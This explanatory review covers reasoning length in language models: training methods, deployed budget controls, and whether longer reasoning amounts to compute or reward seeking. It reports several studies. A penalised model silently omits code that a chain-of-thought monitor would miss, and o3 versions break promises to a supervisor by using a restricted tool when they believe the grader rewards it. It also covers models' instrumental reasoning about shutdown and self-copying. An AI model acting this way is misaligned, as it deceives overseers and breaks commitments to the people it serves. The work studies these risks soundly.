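Developers can also leave the reward unchanged and choose which answers the model learns to imitate. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang and colleagues first let their trillion-parameter model's reasoning grow longer, which produced redundant steps and circular arguments. Training also became unstable, because small numerical differences between the software that generates answers and the software that updates the network accumulated over the very long outputs.

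Tang and colleagues then had this model answer each question several times, kept the shortest right answer, and had the model remove any passages it judged redundant. They trained the original base model to reason by imitating these shortened answers, a step they call self-distillation. Starting again from the base model also cleared out the accumulated numerical errors. They then resumed reinforcement learning with the loss divided by answer length.

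Accuracy rose at each stage. On AIME 2026 it went from 84.2 per cent before self-distillation to 88.1 per cent after it and 92.5 per cent after the second round of reinforcement learning. On AIME problems that the trained model and four other large models all solved, the trained model used 6,368 tokens on average, less than half as many as any of the others. The other models came from different companies and were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the saving came from self-distillation.

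The same basic idea failed in a much smaller experiment. Arora and Zanette had R1-Distill-Qwen-7B write eight answers to each training problem, picked the shortest right ones and trained the model to imitate them. Its AIME score fell from 56.3 to 18.3 per cent, a much larger drop than their length penalty caused. They trained on only about 2,500 examples and did no reinforcement learning afterwards to restore the lost accuracy. The shortest right answers may also be lucky ones that skipped steps the model normally needs, and imitating them would teach the model to skip those steps everywhere. *Ring-Zero* used a far larger model and continued training afterwards, but neither experiment shows which difference mattered most.

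### Side effects on other tasks

A model can keep its accuracy on maths tests while changing in other ways. In early 2026, two researchers looked for such changes after training Qwen3-4B on maths problems with Arora and Zanette's formula. The model's score on AIME 2025 held up, although they tested it with only one attempt per problem.

In one test, the model had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained only one, "independant". Before training, it recited the text word by word and was right in 94 per cent of 100 attempts. After 100 training steps at α = 0.4, it was right in 84 per cent. In half of the failures after training, it had checked paragraph by paragraph and reported no mistakes. The drop in accuracy is about 2.3 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

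The model settled on the coarser method at the start of its reasoning. A length penalty can therefore change how a model approaches a task, as well as how long it keeps reasoning after it has an answer. The model went back to checking each word when the researchers told it to work step by step, so the change was reversible.

Another kind of shortcut appeared in a programming task where the model had to move one function out of a class (a block of related code) and return the complete program. A version trained with an even stronger penalty moved the function correctly, but it often stopped copying the class at the point where the function had been and left out the functions after it. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later function also needed editing, performance recovered fully. The model was omitting only code it would have copied unchanged, but pasting its answer over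 the original file would still delete working code. Nothing in its chain of thought indicated the omission, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed it.

The penalty also made the model more likely to disclose that it had used a hint. The researchers gave it multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought gave the hint as a reason. It did so more often as the penalty increased, and the same happened in two other models. Shorter answers explain only part of the increase, since about 59 per cent of it remained in the most heavily penalised model after the researchers accounted for length. In cases where its reasoning had mentioned the hint, the penalised model was also more likely to say, when asked later, that the hint had influenced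 it.

An earlier test of Arora and Zanette's penalised models had found the opposite, that the penalty made them less open about hints. The two researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to how the tests define openness. The earlier test searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so it counted a chain as open even if it mentioned the professor and then claimed to ignore the advice. The newer test used a language model to judge whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. On the earlier test's models, the keyword search largely reproduced the decline, while the new measure showed a rise.

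Neither measure captures everything a monitor might need. The stricter one gives no credit when a model mentions a hint but falsely denies using it, even though the reader still learns that the hint was there. The hint's position in the prompt also changed the rates considerably, and the researchers found no convincing reason for the increase. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may respond differently.

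Other changes were smaller. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, the penalised models gave more curt refusals and fewer with an explanation, while the overall refusal rate barely changed. A language model acting as judge compared answers to 100 real user requests and found almost no difference in invented facts, confusion, hostile tone or the amount of information given.

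## How do deployed systems limit reasoning length?

Training gives a model a general tendency to reason at greater or lesser length, but the same model may have to answer a trivia question for one user and write a program for the next. Developers therefore let users set a reasoning budget, which is a limit or target for reasoning length. Software enforces some budgets by stopping the model at a set number of tokens. Others rely on the model having learned to keep to them, and these are less exact.

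### Cutting the answer off

The simplest control is a hard cap on tokens. The serving software, which runs the model and passes its text to the user, counts the tokens as they appear and stops generation at the cap. The cap works regardless of the model's behavior, even if the model has no information about it.

Anthropic's *Effort*, a developer guide from November 2026, describes the cap on its Claude models as a hard limit on the reasoning and the reply together. Because the reply comes last, a low cap cuts it off first. OpenAI warned in its own guide that month that a model can reach the cap before it has written any visible text. The user then pays for the reasoning and gets only a notice that the response is incomplete. OpenAI recommends that developers new to its reasoning models leave at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer.

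Users have reported models using up their token limit on reasoning and returning no answer. In *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user posted a record of Gemini 2.5 Pro using 65,535 tokens for reasoning and returning nothing. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, describes GPT-5.4 reasoning even though reasoning was switched off, using up the token cap and returning an empty answer. The fault affected one of OpenAI's two programming interfaces, and a reply suggested using the other.

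A cap also applies to each request separately. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a search engine, makes a new request after each tool result. With a cap of 64,000 tokens per request, an agent that makes 50 requests can still write 3.2 million tokens.

Even within one request, the cap may not count reasoning tokens. In August 2026, APIYI, a company that resells access to models, tested Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max with a cap of one token and was billed for 1,054, of which 1,045 were reasoning. The cap had shortened only the visible answer. This is one reseller's test, and its own software may have caused the problem.

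### Forcing an answer

Like early-stopping probes, software can end the reasoning at a set point and make the model answer from whatever working it has. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues named this method "budget forcing" in their 2025 s1 paper, and also used it in reverse. When their model was about to finish too soon, they blocked the marker that ends the reasoning and inserted the word "Wait", which made the model continue.

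All of Alibaba's reasoning models from Qwen3 onward have a setting that limits reasoning length, according to Qwen's *Thinking*, a guide from April 2026. If a developer sets the limit to 500 tokens, for example, the model stops reasoning at that point and answers immediately.

Forcing a model to answer when it reaches its token limit can recover some of the correct answers that a hard cap loses. Suppose a model gets 100 questions with a limit of 4,000 tokens each. It finishes 70 answers in time, and 60 of these are right. Under a hard cap, the other 30 questions get no answer, so the score is 60. If the software forces an answer instead, perhaps 10 of the 30 are right, and the score is 70. With no limit, the model might have got 15 of them right, for a score of 75.

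Guan and colleagues used probes to show that stopping each chain separately can beat the best single limit for each question, because one limit doesn't suit every chain. They also calculated the best result from choosing only whether to reason at all, which was the worst of the three for the same average number of tokens. That order follows from the definitions, since a limit per question can do everything the all-or-nothing choice can, and separate stopping can do everything a limit can.

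Two chains from the same model on the same question differed by 20 percentage points, on average, in the share of reasoning that came after the best stopping point. A limit that suits one chain will therefore stop another too early or let it run too long.

Where the software enforces the limit, the reasoning should never exceed it. But when APIYI tested Qwen3.8-Max with limits of 128, 512 and 4,096 tokens, the model behaved the same way each time, as if on its low setting. The test is more recent than Alibaba's guide, so the newer model may handle the limit differently, or the reseller's software may not pass it on.

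### Effort levels

The most common control in late 2026 is an effort level, which lets users request more or less reasoning without specifying a number of tokens. The table shows the levels that Anthropic and Google Cloud list for four current models, where "xhigh" means extra high.

| Model | Levels | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
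| Gemini 4 Carbon | low, medium, high | medium |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | low, medium, high, xhigh | high |

OpenAI's scale runs from "none" to "max", and each model accepts only part of it. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, rejects "none".

Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide from July 2026, explains that the software writes the chosen effort level into the prompt and does not otherwise intervene. The model processes the level along with the question, so the setting has an effect only because training has linked it to longer or shorter reasoning. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low level, Claude still reasons about hard enough problems, but less than it would at a higher level.

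Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (2025) describes the reasoning levels as relative guidelines that do not guarantee a token count. In September 2026, Google noted that even the "minimal" level, where a model offers it, does not guarantee that reasoning is off.

Some of these levels replaced numeric limits on reasoning tokens. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a developer could request anything from 128 to 32,768 reasoning tokens. Google Cloud calls this number a soft upper limit, and Google warned that the model might go over or under it. From Gemini 3 onward, Google recommends levels instead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 accept only an effort level and return an error if a developer sends a number of reasoning tokens, according to the Amazon Web Services guide *Adaptive thinking*.

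A level is less precise than a number, and its meaning can change between models. Anthropic advises developers moving from Claude Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5 to retest the levels, because the same level produces a different amount of reasoning on each.

The level sometimes fails to limit reasoning at all. In *thinkingLevel*, another thread on Google's forum, a user reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash at "low" sometimes wrote more than 60,000 reasoning tokens on trivial prompts. The same prompts caused no trouble on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at "minimal". The user had also switched on Google's search tool and suspected that it bypassed the setting. A single report can't show how common such failures are, but it does show that a developer with a strict spending limit also needs a hard cap.

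Effort also affects more than the chain of thought. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that when Claude works as a programming agent at a higher level, it reads more files, checks more of its work and gets further through a task before returning to the user. At a lower level, it is more likely to ask for information than to use tokens finding it. Anthropic warns that on long agent tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 at "low" is more likely to skip a search or a check or to stop early. Similarly, the Qwen model trained with a length penalty stopped checking spelling word by word.

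For Fable 5.2, Anthropic recommends starting at the "high" level because it already provides most of the gain in ability. The "max" level is slower and more expensive than "xhigh", and Anthropic says it often adds little. Ring-Zero's results can be used to calculate how quickly such gains shrink.

### What each step up buys in Ring-Zero

In the last stage of training their trillion-parameter model, Tang and colleagues gave it three modes that work much like effort levels. They sorted the training questions into three groups by difficulty and gave each group its own system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the question) and response window. After training, users select a mode by choosing its system prompt.

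The table shows the windows, the average lengths and the share of correct answers on AIME 2026. The last column is the unweighted average of the scores on all seven maths tests in the evaluation.

| Mode | Window | Average length | AIME 2026 | Seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,000 tokens | 2,353 tokens | 68.8% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 16,000 tokens | 8,085 tokens | 90.8% | 82.8% |
| High | 64,000 tokens | 20,817 tokens | 91.4% | 85.6% |

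(Tang and colleagues give the high mode's window as 64,000 tokens when they describe the training and as 128,000 when they list the results.)

Going from low to medium adds 5,732 tokens to the average answer and 22.0 points to the AIME score, or about 3.8 points per 1,000 tokens. Going from medium to high adds 12,732 tokens and 0.6 points, or about 0.05 points per 1,000 tokens, roughly one eightieth of the earlier rate.

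If a right answer is worth $1 to the user, moving from low to medium mode is worthwhile when a million tokens cost less than about $38, and moving from medium to high is worthwhile only when they cost less than about $0.47. If tokens cost nothing, high mode is the best choice, however small its advantage. A length penalty in training sets this tradeoff between accuracy and token cost once for all questions, whereas modes let the user set it for each question.

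These rates are approximate because Tang and colleagues give one length per mode, apparently averaged over all seven tests, while the score is for AIME 2026 alone. On the seven tests together, the gain is about 3.3 points per 1,000 tokens for the first step and 0.22 for the second. The second step's gain varies by test. On one from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament of February 2025, it raised the score from 80.4 to 86.3 per cent, or about 0.46 points per 1,000 tokens.

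The 0.6-point gain on AIME 2026 may also be chance. Tang and colleagues ran the 30 problems 64 times in each mode, and 0.6 points is about 12 of the resulting 1,920 answers.

Training may partly explain why the longest answers brought only a small gain. Before the model learned the three modes, it scored 92.5 per cent on AIME 2026, more than it later scored in the high mode. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to having too few good examples of very long reasoning and to training the model on short answers in the other two modes. A model trained only for long answers might gain more from the extra tokens.

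The average answer in each mode is well inside its window, so the modes control length. But Tang and colleagues do not report what share of answers reached the limit, and the average does not show it.

### Telling the model how much is left

None of these controls shows the model how many tokens it has left. In June 2026, Anthropic was testing a feature that does this for long agent tasks on four Claude models, according to its guide *Task budgets*. The developer sets a token limit for the whole task, and Anthropic's software inserts a running countdown into the text that the model processes.

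In the guide's example, Claude has a budget of 100,000 tokens to look for security problems in a program. Claude writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a command, which leaves 95,000. The command returns 2,800 tokens of output, and Claude writes another 4,000, which leaves 88,200. Another 1,200 tokens of output and a 6,000-token report leave 81,000. The budget therefore counts what the model reads from its tools as well as what it writes.

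The countdown for the whole task is advisory, and Claude may exceed it if stopping halfway through an action would be more disruptive than finishing it. Anthropic therefore recommends also setting a hard cap on each request.

If the token budget is clearly too small for a task, Claude may decline to start, do a much smaller version or stop early with a partial result. This can happen, for example, when a programming task that should take hours is given 20,000 tokens, the smallest budget allowed. Anthropic advises developers who see unexpected refusals to raise the budget before looking for other causes.

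Anthropic also describes a common mistake in which a developer's program subtracts tokens that the countdown has already counted. The displayed number then falls too fast, and Claude finishes sooner than it needs to because it responds to that number rather than to the tokens it has actually used.

The guide doesn't report how often Claude overruns a budget or by how much. The model that far overran its token limit in Arora and Zanette's test was much older and had only an instruction, with no countdown. The two cases suggest that a model has to learn to keep to a budget and needs a way to track it. Measuring how closely a model complies would require giving it the same tasks under different stated budgets.

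### What Ring-Zero calls "context anxiety"

Tang and colleagues report that Ring-Zero learned to react to its context window even though it had no countdown. When an answer approaches what the model treats as its limit, they write, the model abandons its working and guesses. They call this "context anxiety" and attribute it to the reward, since an answer without a proper ending earns none, while a guess may be right.

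Their reward favours guessing even more strongly than that. It gives 1 point for correct format and 1 point for a correct answer, and a response that the software cuts off gets neither. Suppose the model has a 20 per cent chance of finishing its working inside the window, in which case its answer will be right. Continuing then scores 0.4 points on average, while a correctly formatted guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right scores 1.05. If the reward counted only correctness, continuing would score 0.20 and guessing 0.05, so guessing scores higher only because of the format point. Over many episodes, this reward would make late guesses more common whether or not anything in the model resembles anxiety.

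The evidence that this happened is one example. The model was asked how many triangles there are in a 10 × 10 grid of squares with one diagonal drawn across it. After some attempts at counting, it wrote that, given "the time I've invested and the ambiguity", it would make an educated guess, and it answered 20. The right answer is 110. The diagonal passes corner to corner through 55 squares (10 of side 1, 9 of side 2 and so on up to the whole grid) and divides each into two triangles. The model had counted only the 20 smallest.

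Tang and colleagues do not report how long this answer was, how close it came to the window or how often such guesses occur. In another of their examples, the model says it will "wing it", and they suggest that it picked up the phrasing from internet forums in its pretraining text. The triangle guess could have the same source, or it could be a reaction to the limit. Running the same hard questions in all three modes and counting the guesses would help distinguish these explanations. A habit copied from forum text should not depend much on the window, while a reaction to the limit should appear earliest in the low mode.

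## Is a model that reasons longer seeking compute?

A model that writes 10,000 tokens where it once wrote 1,000 uses more computation, but it is seeking compute only if it writes the extra tokens because they make a reward or a goal easier to reach. The extra length could be a habit left over from how the training algorithm updates the network. The model could also have learned to use more tokens where they make a right answer more likely. Or it could represent computation as something it can get more of, with writing tokens as just one way to get it.

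| Explanation | Where answers should lengthen | Effect of a stated token price | Other sources of computation, if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Also where length doesn't help | Little or none | Mostly unused |
| Spending | Where length raises accuracy | Shorter answers at higher prices | Mostly unused |
| Acquisition | Where length raises accuracy | Shorter answers at higher prices | Used when they help more than they cost |

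Spending is compute seeking within an episode, while habit isn't compute seeking. Spending and acquisition look the same when the model can only write tokens, so telling them apart requires offering the model another source of computation. The same model could also fit different explanations on different questions.

### The case for each explanation

Fatemi and colleagues argue that longer answers are a habit, "a side effect of minimizing loss" and not a deliberate strategy. The best evidence is from cases where extra length can't have helped, such as their own run on four problems that the model never solved, or Ring-Zero's length inertia on questions it already answered correctly.

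They also argue more broadly that reinforcement learning only minimises a loss, so any change in length must come from that and not from the model's own inclination to reason more. This doesn't rule out such an inclination, because everything the model learns in this training comes from minimising the loss, including how to solve equations. If it learned to use tokens well, it would learn that in the same way.

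DeepSeek says R1 uses fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, which favours the view that it is spending compute rather than seeking it. Training could plausibly produce this pattern, since long attempts earn more reward on hard questions but hardly any more on easy ones. But R1 still writes a lot on easy questions. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, a 2025 study of the model's reasoning, found that it averaged 1,388 tokens on the school problems in GSM8K without a tight token limit. Forcing it to answer sooner cut its output by nearly half without much loss of accuracy.

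Longer answers to harder questions are also weaker evidence than they seem that a model weighs the benefit of more tokens against the penalty for using them. People search longer for lost keys when the keys are well hidden, because they stop when they find them. A model that stops once it has found and checked an answer will also write more on hard questions, without estimating how much the next thousand tokens would help. It would be better evidence if the length changed when the penalty per token changed.

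The case for treating longer reasoning as compute seeking rests on Yudkowsky's argument that any system powerful enough to find right answers among many wrong ones will have subgoals that help it do so. Applied to verifiable-reward training, this argument implies that a general tendency to obtain computation would help on far more tasks than a habit such as rechecking sums, because more computation helps with almost every task.

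In a draft on instrumental convergence, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to one step in arguments of this kind. He argues that a resource can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become one, because the money is worth less to him than the time it would take. Likewise, an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to improve its own mind first, since that would delay the delivery.

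Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were picked at random from all possible desires. He finds some general tendencies, such as a preference for choices that leave less to chance, but no tendency to gather resources or improve its own thinking. This doesn't carry over directly to a model trained to answer questions, because its goals, if it has any, would not be random, and computation is unusually useful for answering questions. His distinction still applies, because the model would have reason to obtain more computation only when the expected benefit outweighed the drawbacks.

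### When another token is worth writing

That comparison is the basis of rational metareasoning, the study of how a reasoner with limited resources should decide what to think about and when to stop. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out its principles in 1991, treating each computation as an action to choose or reject. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the deliberation. A sensible reasoner continues while this value is positive. For a question with a checkable answer, it is

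value of n more tokens = v(p₁ − p₀) − cn

Here v is the reward for a right answer, p₀ is the chance of being right if the model answers now, p₁ is the chance after n more tokens, and c is the penalty per token.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 53.0 per cent with reasoning off, using 1,943 tokens on average, and 77.1 per cent with reasoning on, using 8,728. Reasoning added 0.241 to the chance of a right answer and used 6,785 extra tokens. If a right answer is worth 1 and the penalty is 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, the extra tokens incur a penalty of 0.136, so reasoning is worthwhile. At 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, the penalty is 0.339 and reasoning isn't worthwhile. The break-even penalty is about 0.036 per 1,000 tokens.

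These are averages over many questions, but a sensible reasoner would make the comparison for each question. The model already answers about half of them correctly without reasoning, so most of the benefit must come from the other half.

Evaluating one small step at a time can also make a reasoner stop too early. Suppose the next 1,000 tokens of a proof attempt would not raise the chance of success, but 4,000 would raise it from 20 to 50 per cent. At a penalty of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, the 4,000 tokens incur a penalty of 0.20 and raise the expected reward by 0.30, so they are worth using. A reasoner that looked only 1,000 tokens ahead would stop. The value of a computation includes the value of the later computations it makes possible.

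Plain verifiable-reward training does not penalize extra tokens, so a sensible reasoner has no reason to avoid those that neither help nor harm. Much of what developers call waste is therefore not a mistake by the standard the model trained on. A model fails the test more clearly if it continues when more reasoning is likely to lower accuracy, stops when more reasoning would help enough to justify the extra tokens, or ignores a penalty for longer reasoning that the task makes explicit.

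### Do models spend tokens sensibly?

Some models stop reasoning well before they reach their token limit. *ReasonLab* (2026) found that models answering multiple-choice questions at a medium reasoning setting used an average of 590 to 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, or 7 to 20 per cent of their limit. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added only 0.5 to 2.1 percentage points of accuracy. Stopping early was reasonable if most of the remaining tokens would have added little. This behaviour is also evidence against the idea that models use as much compute as they can get, although the medium setting itself encourages shorter reasoning.

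Other models stop too soon. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) compares ordinary agents with agents that have an explicit step for deciding what work to do next. Across four benchmarks and three frontier models, the agents with this step scored higher in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. They also used more of their token allowance, whereas ordinary agents often stopped improving as the allowance grew. The ordinary agents may have left useful computation unused, which would be odd for a system with a strong drive to obtain more. However, some of the gain came from using computation better, so the unused tokens might not have helped the ordinary agents much.

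Models have also erred in the opposite direction, by reasoning for too long. Nohara and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model without a length penalty. If the extra length lowered its accuracy, the model failed the test even when its use of compute isn't counted against it.

*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave models exams of 5, 10 or 20 maths problems, with a single token budget for each exam. There was no set penalty per token, but any token used on one problem was unavailable for the rest. Each problem had a visible number of points, and the prompt told the model to maximise its total score. A sensible reasoner would favour problems that offer many points for few tokens and abandon those it was unlikely to solve.

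The seven models, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, mostly worked through the problems in the order they appeared. The researchers measured how closely effort followed each feature of a problem, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

| Relation with tokens spent on a problem | 5 problems | 10 problems | 20 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
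| Greater difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| More points | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |

Harder problems got more tokens, but less consistently as more problems shared the budget. The number of points a problem was worth had almost no effect on how many tokens it got. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models react to difficulty once they start working on a problem and do not plan for it in advance.

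The models also used many tokens on problems they were unlikely to solve. In one set of ten-problem exams, 32 per cent of the reasoning tokens went to problems that the same model had already failed when given up to 40,960 tokens for each one. One failed attempt doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, but it does make more reasoning less likely to help. When the researchers put the hardest problems first and gave them the fewest points, the two strongest models mostly worked in the order given, and their scores were 16 to 19 points lower on average than with the easiest problems first.

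Asking the models to plan made them spread their effort over more problems, but did not shift it towards the more valuable ones. In the longest exams, the five smaller models did serious work on 54 per cent of the problems, up from 40 per cent without planning, while the relation between effort and points fell from +0.16 to +0.08.

This is the best evidence that models don't judge well how many tokens to use, at least across several questions. They may still judge this well within one question, where training gives them practice. If each training episode contains one problem, the model doesn't learn that tokens used on one problem are unavailable for another. The prompt also stated the budget without a running count, so a model might have tried to save tokens but misjudged how many it had used.

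Training can improve this judgement. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to begin each response by choosing no thinking, short thinking or long thinking. Answers in the two brief modes were more accurate than those in the long mode, which suggests that the model was choosing the brief modes for easier problems. Its answers to MATH-500 became 41 per cent shorter, falling from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while its accuracy fell from 79.6 to 78.2 per cent. That trade is worthwhile if saving 1,000 tokens is worth more than about 0.007 of a right answer. If saving tokens has no value, the trade is a small loss.

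Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, trained models to predict how much reasoning a problem would need and to skip problems that weren't worth attempting. This improved scores under tight shared budgets. In one maths comparison, the gain was 417 per cent over the best alternative using the same underlying model, though a relative gain that large usually means the alternative scored very low. These results, and the need to train Ring-Zero's three reasoning modes separately, suggest that plain verifiable-reward training doesn't reliably teach models to judge how much to reason, although they can learn to.

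### Does training for reward make a model want reward?

To count as acquiring compute, a model must have a goal and represent computation as a means to it, as well as use tokens skilfully. One popular argument is that the goal follows from the definition of reinforcement learning, because training maximises reward and a well-trained model will therefore want reward and whatever helps it get more.

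Alex Turner rejected this argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He wrote that reward is a signal that changes the network. Suppose a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before each press, the network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up. This process need not create a desire for button presses. If the AI later learns how the button works, it has no obvious reason to press it, since doing so would only make it more likely to press the button again.

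Turner also answered the objection that training selects for models that get a lot of reward. It does, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an AI earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but that did not make spreading them people's main aim.

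When a model reaches a right answer after a second check, training makes it more likely to check in similar situations. The model could learn a habit of checking, or a good sense of when to check, without developing any desire for reward or tokens.

Turner's argument rules out only one reason a model might acquire compute. He expects a trained AI to value things related to its task, such as putting rubbish away. By instrumental convergence, he argues, it would then refuse to press the button because pressing it might replace that goal with another. A model that came to value correct answers could want more computation for the same reason as the oracle, even if it did not care about reward.

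The essay has limits that matter for language models. Turner added a note in 2023 that the essay concerns algorithms such as PPO, which adjust behaviour directly. He also wrote in the essay that he had not analysed the effect of first training a language model on text. Such a model has read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner accepted that if someone decides to eat pizza because it will be rewarding, the reward strengthens that way of deciding. A language model could start reinforcement learning with similar thoughts, which training could then strengthen.

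Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, make a broader reply. They agree that training doesn't guarantee a model that seeks reward, but argue that several kinds of motivation would earn equally high reward, including:

- a desire for reward itself, or for something closely tied to it
- a long-term goal that leads the model to score well so that it keeps its influence
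- a patchwork of narrower motives, each suited to some of the training tasks

Since all of these can produce the same behaviour in training, we can't tell from a high score which one a model has. A tendency to keep checking could easily be part of the patchwork. Mallen and Shlegeris think varied training weakens the case for a patchwork, because a general motive can guide the model on new tasks where no narrow one applies. But narrow motives are faster to act on, and developers may not use enough kinds of reward to make a general motive necessary. Their argument makes reward-seeking plausible but doesn't show how likely it is.

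Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI have since tested for it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). They changed what versions of OpenAI's o3 believed about the grader, the program that scores them. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish a programming task. The first copy would break the promise more often than the second if the model followed its grader, and less often if it followed the leadership.

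| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during reinforcement learning. The tendency to follow the grader over users or developers also rose in tests of neutral programming-style choices, while other authorities gained much less influence. To check the method, the researchers trained other models to defer to one known authority. In a shorter account of the work, they report that the method correctly identified that authority in each model on short programming tasks. OpenAI has separately found that o3 reasoned more about how its tasks were graded as its capabilities training progressed.

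These results weaken the expectation that reward would stay a minor influence. They don't settle Turner's main claim, because the researchers count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whether it wants approval for its own sake or for some other purpose. Turner's stricter test requires the model to reliably choose reward over completing the task. In one transcript that comes close to this, a user asked for a random odd number, stray text described a grader that rewards even ones, and the model answered 4. The researchers picked this example by hand, so it shows that such behaviour happens but not how often. The tested versions had received no safety training, and none of the tests measured reasoning length or requests for computation.

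### Does verifiable-reward training increase power-seeking answers?

If this training teaches models to acquire resources, it might also make other kinds of instrumental behaviour more common. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested for this in 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think saved at different points in training. They gave each version the same 76 scenarios on topics such as avoiding shutdown, hacking, self-copying and deception, and another language model judged whether the responses showed instrumental reasoning.

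The share that showed instrumental behaviour was 25.0 per cent before the model learned from preferences between answers and 38.2 per cent afterwards. It reached 46.1 per cent at step 200 of verifiable-reward training, then fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the share also fell overall, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent. These figures don't fit a steady growth in instrumental behaviour.

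The evidence about compute is indirect, because no scenario tests whether a model seeks more of it. A second judge agreed with the first on only 69 per cent of the answers on average, and on 55 per cent at the peak. The researchers limited each response to 1,024 tokens. If later versions reasoned longer, the limit may have cut off more of their responses before they reached a decision, which could explain part of the fall.

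Answers to such scenarios also depend heavily on wording. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) reports that a short addition to the prompt, either encouraging or discouraging this behaviour, shifted the rate by 79 percentage points in a 30-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model. A score on one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence of a stable drive.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

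The experiments closest to a direct test examine whether models can manage a budget that someone else sets. *BAGEN* (2026) has agents estimate partway through a task how many more tokens they need, or declare the task impossible within the limit. *AgentTime* (2026) tests whether agents can judge how long they have been working and keep going for the time requested. In *PORA* (2026), a separate controller chooses a short or long reasoning allowance before each action, so the reasoning model never requests more. No published experiment seems to have let a reasoning model obtain extra tokens or time for a stated penalty and measured when it did so.

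Such an experiment could start by measuring a model's accuracy on each question at several lengths. The model would then get 1,000 tokens per question and a tool that provides 3,000 more in exchange for a deduction from its score. The table shows the best choice for three invented questions when a right answer is worth 1 point.

| Question | Right with 1,000 tokens | Right with 4,000 tokens | Extra tokens free | 0.02 per 1,000 | 0.10 per 1,000 |
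|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 96% | Buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |
| Hard | 40% | 55% | Buy | Buy | Don't buy |
| Out of reach | 2% | 2% | No difference | Don't buy | Don't buy |

On the hard question, for example, the extra tokens add 0.15 and cost 0.06 at the lower price or 0.30 at the higher one. A model with only a habit of long reasoning would use up its 1,000 tokens on all three questions, and any purchases it made would not follow the prices. A model whose purchases closely followed the table would be weighing the value of computation. That would go beyond using its existing tokens well, because buying more takes a separate action.

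The researchers could test for acquisition more firmly by adding a source of computation that the model had never used in training, such as a second copy of itself working on the same question. They would then increase the penalty on tokens and see whether the model switched to the copy. A model that represents computation as a resource should switch when the copy offers more accuracy for the same penalty. It should also not use the copy on the question that is out of reach.

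The experiment would need a decoy tool with no bearing on the answer, such as one that changes the colour of the page, because models trained as agents may call any tool they find. The researchers would subtract the rate at which the model uses the decoy from the rate at which it uses the sources of computation.

A model might also follow the prices just because they are in the prompt, as it would any other instruction. Researchers could avoid this problem with the method that Højmark and colleagues used. They could train one copy of a model on documents describing a grader that charges for tokens, and another on documents describing a grader that doesn't, then give both copies the same questions with no price in the prompt. If both copies wrote the same amount, that would suggest habit, provided both had absorbed the documents. If the copy that expected a charge wrote less, and cut most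 where the extra tokens had helped least, then how much it wrote would depend on what it believed about the charge.

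## What keeps the spending inside one episode, and when would it spread?

When a model answers a maths problem during verifiable-reward training, it can't take matter, money or machines from anyone. Even if it sought computation as single-mindedly as the machine in the Riemann thought experiment, it could only keep writing until the response window closed. The case for calling longer reasoning harmless rests on this, and it needs four conditions:

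- The model has no source of computation except the tokens it writes.
- A limit that the model can't change ends the episode.
- The reward depends only on the answer in this episode.
- Nothing the model does in one episode affects another.

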